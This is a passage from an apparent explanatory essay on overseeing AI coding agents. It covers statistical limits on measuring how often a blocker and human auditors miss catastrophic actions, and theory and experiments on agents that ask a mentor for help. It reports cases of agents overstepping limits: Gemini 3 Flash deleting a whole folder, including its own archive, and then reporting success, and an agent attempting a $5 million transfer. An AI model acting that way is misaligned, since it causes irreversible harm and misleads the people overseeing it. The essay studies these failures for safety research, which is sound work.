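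As an invented example, suppose a blocker stops any action that scores 0.01 or higher. In a test on 1,000 catastrophic actions, it catches all of them, but ten score below 0.08 and one of those scores below 0.04. The score cutoff halves when the fraction of actions below it falls tenfold. If that pattern continues, one catastrophic action in 10,000 will score below 0.02, and one in 100,000 will score below 0.01 and get through. The operator can therefore estimate a miss rate of 0.001% from 1,000 examples, whereas the rule of three would give only an upper bound of 0.3%.

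The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the pattern continues. Jones and colleagues extrapolated across up to three orders of magnitude. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A tenfold error is large for someone who will accept only a 1% risk. Extrapolating from near misses also can't estimate the risk of a kind of catastrophe that the blocker doesn't recognise at all.

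### Manufactured catastrophes

The easiest way to get 3,000 examples of catastrophic actions is to create them, as Apollo Research did to test auto mode. If the blocker misses none of them, its miss rate on similar actions is at most 0.1%.

How much that proves about real catastrophes depends on how closely the examples resemble them. Anthropic's classifier missed real overeager actions three times as often as artificial leaks, so a good result for one kind of danger may not hold for another. The examples also need to be varied. If a model writes 100 versions of each of 30 scenarios, and the blocker either catches every version of a scenario or misses every version, the test has only 30 independent cases. Even if the blocker caught them all, the test would show only that its miss rate is at most about 10%.

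*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure by searching for it does not show how likely it is to occur. If an attacker gets past a blocker after 26 minutes, the blocker has a gap, but the agent may run into that gap every day or never.

### When the auditors are wrong

All these calculations assume that auditors judge correctly. If an auditor recognises only a share r of the catastrophes that got through, clean audits show only that q × r is at most 3/B, so the safe horizon shrinks to rδB/3.

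If reviewers refused 76% of unsafe requests, as those with the best prompt in the invoice experiment did, the audits would cover 25 later actions instead of 33. If they stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the audits would cover between four and five. The number may be even lower, because auditors are looking for the catastrophes that the classifier missed, and the testers stopped only 5% of those. At that rate, 10,000 clean audits would cover fewer than two later actions.

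Operators can estimate r by planting known catastrophic actions among those audited, but the estimate also has a confidence interval. An auditor who catches all 50 planted cases may still miss up to 6% of similar ones.

False alarms by auditors make the escape rate look too high. If an auditor wrongly calls one harmless action in 1,000 catastrophic, 10,000 audits will produce about ten supposed escapes and hide any real rate below 0.1%. False alarms are easier to fix than missed catastrophes, because a second person can carefully examine the ten flagged actions, while finding the misses would mean rechecking the thousands of actions the auditor passed, which amounts to repeating the whole audit.

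Language models could label far more actions than people can, but they also make errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines many model labels with a few human ones, using limits on how often the model is wrong. It groups cases by the model's confidence so that people can label those where the model is least reliable. This helps with common failures. To establish an escape rate of one in 100 million, though, the operator would have to know the model's error rates to about the same precision, which is as hard as the original problem.

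### When the actions change

The audited actions also have to come from the same mix of actions that the agent will propose later. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that they knew of no way to use a measurement from one environment to determine reliability in another. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers regain full confidence only after another long run without failures. Anthropic has replaced the model behind its classifier once since March, and coding agents change at least as often.

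Angell and colleagues found that harmlessly rewording a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues didn't study such shifts, and they note that attackers may adapt their questions to the model.

Suppose a share s of later actions are of a kind the auditors never sampled. In the worst case, all of them are catastrophes that get through, so the limit on the escape rate rises from 3/B to about 3/B + s. After 10,000 clean audits, one new kind of action in 10,000 raises the limit only from 0.03% to 0.04%. But an operator who needs an escape rate of one in 100 million would have to know that fewer than one later action in 100 million is of a new kind, which no number of audits of past actions can establish.

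## Can a learner that rarely asks for help still avoid catastrophe?

In theory, a learner that rarely asks for help can still avoid catastrophe if it recognises every unfamiliar situation and a reliable person answers whenever it asks. Audits of past actions can't establish how a system will handle a new kind of action, but a learner that notices the novelty can ask before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that such a learner can ask about a shrinking share of its steps while its risk of catastrophe approaches that of the person it asks. The proof concerns very long horizons, though, and in a run of a million steps the learner might still have to ask about most of them.

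### Payoffs that multiply

At each step in the model, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The mentor's action then takes effect. Each step's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole horizon.

The learner never sees these payoffs. A driver who runs a red light and arrives safely knows there was no crash, but not how likely one was. The learner can therefore find out what is safe only from the mentor's answers.

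The learner's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's chance. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe over the whole time horizon 99% of the time and the learner 96%, the regret is 0.03, or three percentage points of added risk.

Ordinary online learning, like the low-stakes guarantee, requires only that the average regret per step shrink. Total regret can still grow, which is unacceptable if it counts expected catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as the horizon grows.

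The operator fixes the horizon in advance, and the learner uses stricter settings for a longer one. Although risk accumulates as a learner keeps acting, one set up for a billion steps therefore takes less total risk over its full run than one set up for a million.

### Why a few questions can be too few

An answer about one situation helps in another only if the two have something in common. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. They describe each situation by n numbers, so the distance between any two situations can be measured. Using an answer from a situation at distance d lowers the payoff by at most L × d, where L is a constant.

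Even with this assumption and a perfect mentor, a learner can face near-certain catastrophe. In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses between two actions. The proof divides this interval into equal regions and tosses a coin in each to decide which action is right. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the region, but its payoff falls towards the middle as steeply as L allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the learner predict it in the next.

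Suppose the learner takes a million steps and asks 10,000 questions, there are 20,000 regions, and L is 1. At least half of the regions get no question. About 500,000 steps fall in those regions, and the learner guesses wrong on about half of them, or 250,000. Each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 80,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes is about 3.1. The learner has about a 4% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would have avoided it every time.

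The proof needs more regions than questions but far fewer regions than steps. Such a number always exists if the share of steps the learner asks about shrinks toward zero. With too many regions, such as a million, the learner would have to guess almost everywhere, but each mistake would add so little risk that even a learner that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With twice as many regions as questions, a learner that asks about a share s of its steps faces roughly 1/(32s) expected catastrophes, or 3.1 if it asks about 1% of its steps and 31 if it asks about 0.1%.

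This is a worst case, and most work is more predictable than a series of coin tosses. But some of a coding agent's work is nearly as unpredictable. If the names of storage volumes are random strings of letters and digits, learning that one volume is disposable doesn't help predict whether the next one is.

### How the learner decides when to ask

The mentor in the coin-toss construction follows no pattern. To rule out such mentors, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy (the rule that links situations to actions) belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every combination of answers. Rules of the form "allow deletions below a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can forbid a small deletion and allow a larger one. In the coin-toss construction,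 the VC dimension equals the number of regions, which grows without limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated on a few hard cases. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

The learner begins with a list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them all equal weight. It then decides what to do as follows:

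1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor, whatever the situation, and reduces the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and sees which action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even that one is too far away, it asks the mentor. If not, it takes the proposed action.

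The last step depends on both the action and the situation. A learner that has seen the mentor refuse a hundred deletions and never make one would ask before its first deletion, even in a folder it knows well.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how much each mistake can raise the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the learner runs for a million steps and each situation is described by one number, and ignore constants and logarithms. Asking at random on a tenth of its steps, or 100,000 times, keeps the learner to about 100 mistakes. It also asks whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 1/10,000 of the range away, which adds only about 10,000 questions. Each mistake then adds at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, so 100 mistakes add at most 1%.

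In general, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both get much worse as n grows, because covering a space with more dimensions takes far more points. At a spacing of a tenth, covering a line of length one takes ten points, while covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes ten billion. With n = 10 and a million steps, the learner asks about 720,000 questions and still adds about a 52% risk of catastrophe. Reducing that risk to 1% would take a horizon of 10^42 steps.

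These figures show how the bounds grow and are not forecasts. The logarithm alone would multiply the regret by about 14 at this horizon. Still, the figures suggest that the theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. At 30 seconds per question, 720,000 questions would take 6,000 hours, while a person could judge all million actions in about 8,300 hours. A coding agent's situation would also surely take more than ten numbers to describe.

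### When actions cannot be undone

The 2024 model compares the learner and the mentor on the same series of situations, so the learner isn't penalized for steering itself into a worse one. It also doesn't measure whether the learner gets any work done. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues removed both restrictions in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). In their model, each action affects which situation comes next, some changes are permanent, and the learner has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe.

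Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, a learner can't tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by resetting the learner, or by judging it only on how well it does after its past mistakes. By that second standard, a learner that has entered Hell is doing as well as it can. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner's reward on its own path with the reward on the path the mentor would have taken.

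They found that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor, without modification. The learner never sees payoffs, so its guarantee has to hold for every payoff function that fits the assumptions, including one that treats arriving in some particular set of situations as the catastrophe. The learner must therefore end up in roughly the same situations as the mentor, with roughly the same probabilities.

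The proof splits the lost reward into what the learner loses by reaching worse situations and what it loses by choosing worse actions there. Together, these losses are at most T + 1 times the bound on catastrophe regret. Since that bound approaches zero as T grows, the total loss grows more slowly than T, and the average loss per step also approaches zero.

The newer algorithm also needs fewer questions. Its regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), and its questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, again without constants and logarithms, the two compare like this:

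| Numbers describing a situation | Questions, 2024 | Added risk, 2024 | Questions, 2025 | Added risk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% | 530,000 | 53% |

With one dimension, the improvement is larger than it appears in the table. An operator could set the newer algorithm to ask 50,000 random questions and 50,000 about unfamiliar situations. It would then make about 20 mistakes, each with at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe, so the added risk would be at most about 0.04%. With ten dimensions, there is hardly any improvement.

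Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a data set of earlier decisions, so that the learner wouldn't have to ask questions across the whole space. Companies that run coding agents already have logs of approved actions, but a learner trained on a log full of careless approvals would become careless too.

### Agents that plan for the worst

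In two earlier proposals, the agent uses Bayesian reasoning instead of distances. It has a list of hypotheses about how the world works, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it gains experience.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that sets aside its least likely hypotheses and plans for the worst of the rest. A "95% pessimistic" agent keeps just enough of the most likely hypotheses to cover 95% of its belief. It scores each plan by the expected reward under whichever of these hypotheses is worst for that plan, then chooses the plan with the highest score. It tends to let a mentor act instead when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

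Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking falls towards zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event, as long as a computer could detect the event within certain limits. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it beforehand.

The argument starts with an altered version of the true hypothesis about the world, in which all reward stops forever once the event happens. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour either one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the altered hypothesis in its set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or lets the mentor act.

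The chance that this protection ever fails is at most the share of belief the agent ignores divided by its initial belief in the altered hypothesis. If that initial belief is one in a million, keeping the risk to 1% means the agent can ignore no more than one part in 100 million of its belief, so it would have to take a huge number of strange possibilities seriously.

The rule applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent would probably leave the first use of any new tool to its mentor. The protection also ends once the mentor has caused the event. If an engineer deliberately deletes an old production database, deleting production databases is no longer unprecedented. Deleting one that customers use would still be unprecedented, so the agent should continue to avoid that.

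In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had already studied "traps", states that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. Her agent has an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best action at least some small fraction of the time. The agent takes an action on its own only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor would sometimes take that action. Otherwise it delegates the decision to the advisor. It learns from what the advisor does and discards hypotheses that become too unlikely.

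This agent can eventually outperform its advisor, because the advisor only has to be safe and occasionally right. It also asks for help far less often. If it plans about a million steps ahead, it delegates on the order of 32 times (the fourth root of a million) and loses about 3% of the possible reward. But the worst-case bounds also grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With a hundred hypotheses, both figures are about 1,000 times larger, and the bound on lost reward exceeds the total possible reward.

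Kosoy's proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Plaut and colleagues object that a learner with finitely many states can eventually ask about every one, whereas real situations never repeat exactly. Cohen and Hutter allow almost any computable world, but their agent would take far too much computation to build. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent with the same problem. Control passes to a mentor the first time an event fits a simple description of catastrophe, and the mentor can shut the agent down. This works only if the mentor never causes such an event, and the mentor may be unable to stop a successor the agent has already created.

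### A mentor who is always safe and always available

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time, a learner with zero regret could too. Plaut and colleagues argue that anyone who can't find a mentor who is almost always safe should perhaps not use AI for the task.

A mentor in these models chooses an action instead of approving one, so people who approve most of the dangerous commands they see, as Anthropic's testers did, may be better mentors than their approvals suggest. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions, even one they would never stumble into. The testers would probably have typed very few of the commands they approved. An agent that asked "What would you do here?" might therefore get safer answers than one that asked for permission, though each answer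 would take longer.

The 2024 and 2025 proofs also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation. In a real company, two engineers on different shifts may disagree about what is safe to delete, and the rules may change after a customer complains. The learner would then give less weight to policies that were right when it last asked.

The agent also has to wait for the mentor's answer, as with human blocking in the Atari games. *When to ASK* (2026) replaces the human mentor with a language model, which the agent consults only when its own uncertainty is high. This reduces the wait, but the agent then depends on the language model's judgement of situations that may be unfamiliar to both.

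In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can abstain from acting, and must decide when to. A coding agent could abstain from an unfamiliar deletion with little downside, but abstaining halfway through a task can do harm, just as blocking an action can.

### Can agents tell when a situation is unfamiliar?

The 2024 and 2025 algorithms need to measure exactly how far a new situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In the one-dimensional example, the learner asked about 10,000 unfamiliar situations. If its detector missed 1% of them, the learner would act in 100 without asking, and the limit on the harm from a mistake would not apply in those. The detector's miss rate would then matter much as a blocker's does.

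The measure of similarity also has to reflect differences in risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place the two spots far apart. Similarly, two deletion commands can differ by one character when one targets a test database and the other targets the live one. A detector that compares the text would treat the live command as familiar if it had already seen the test command.

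One experiment shows how a detector can miss the one thing that has changed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training. In the tests it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. The agent could ask for help from a second agent that had trained on the test version.

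Asking for help when it was unsure of its next move improved the agent's results, but it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual image worked somewhat better. Neither approach beat asking at random times, probably because random requests sometimes came early enough to help.

The researchers then trained two more systems on the test version to learn when asking for help was worthwhile. The first saw the game's images and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second saw only the agent's internal representation of the game. It asked mostly near ledges, and less often when the coin was visible than when it wasn't. The agent apparently didn't represent the coin, because running right had been enough to earn its reward. A detector that relies on an agent's internal representation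 could likewise miss a danger that the agent never learned to represent.

Broader tests were no more encouraging. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, using 19 tasks drawn from games and simulated robotics. No method came first in more than three tasks, and asking at random, at a tuned frequency, did surprisingly well. Simple scores of the agent's confidence beat a detector of unfamiliar inputs in ten of the 19 tasks.

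These tests measured average reward, which makes random asking look better than it would if they had measured catastrophes. If one action is fatal, an agent that asks for help on a random 10% of its steps will take that action without asking 90% of the time. The theory also uses random questions, but only to correct the learner's policy. It relies on the detector to limit the damage from any single mistake.

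Agents built on language models can ask for help in plain words, but they often don't. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task whose instructions went from archiving a single file to deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. In another case, an agent attempted a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

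In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents recognise that they need to ask for help. They removed or muddled three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could recover each fact by asking a simulated person the right question. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing or unclear. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. It resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the programming tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14% and 24% respectively.

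Most of the gaps became visible only as the agent worked. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the description of a database task but could not explore the database, it found only 11% of the gaps. An agent therefore can't ask all its questions at the start and has to keep noticing gaps as it works.

Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions that covered the missing facts in a task, and it became better at both asking and finishing tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database work, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of cases in which to ask. But the questions in these tasks concerned missing facts, and an agent can have every fact it needs to finish a task without realising that its next command is irreversible. The simulated person also answered immediately from a prepared list, so the tests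 did not show how the agents would manage with a mentor who is busy or mistaken.
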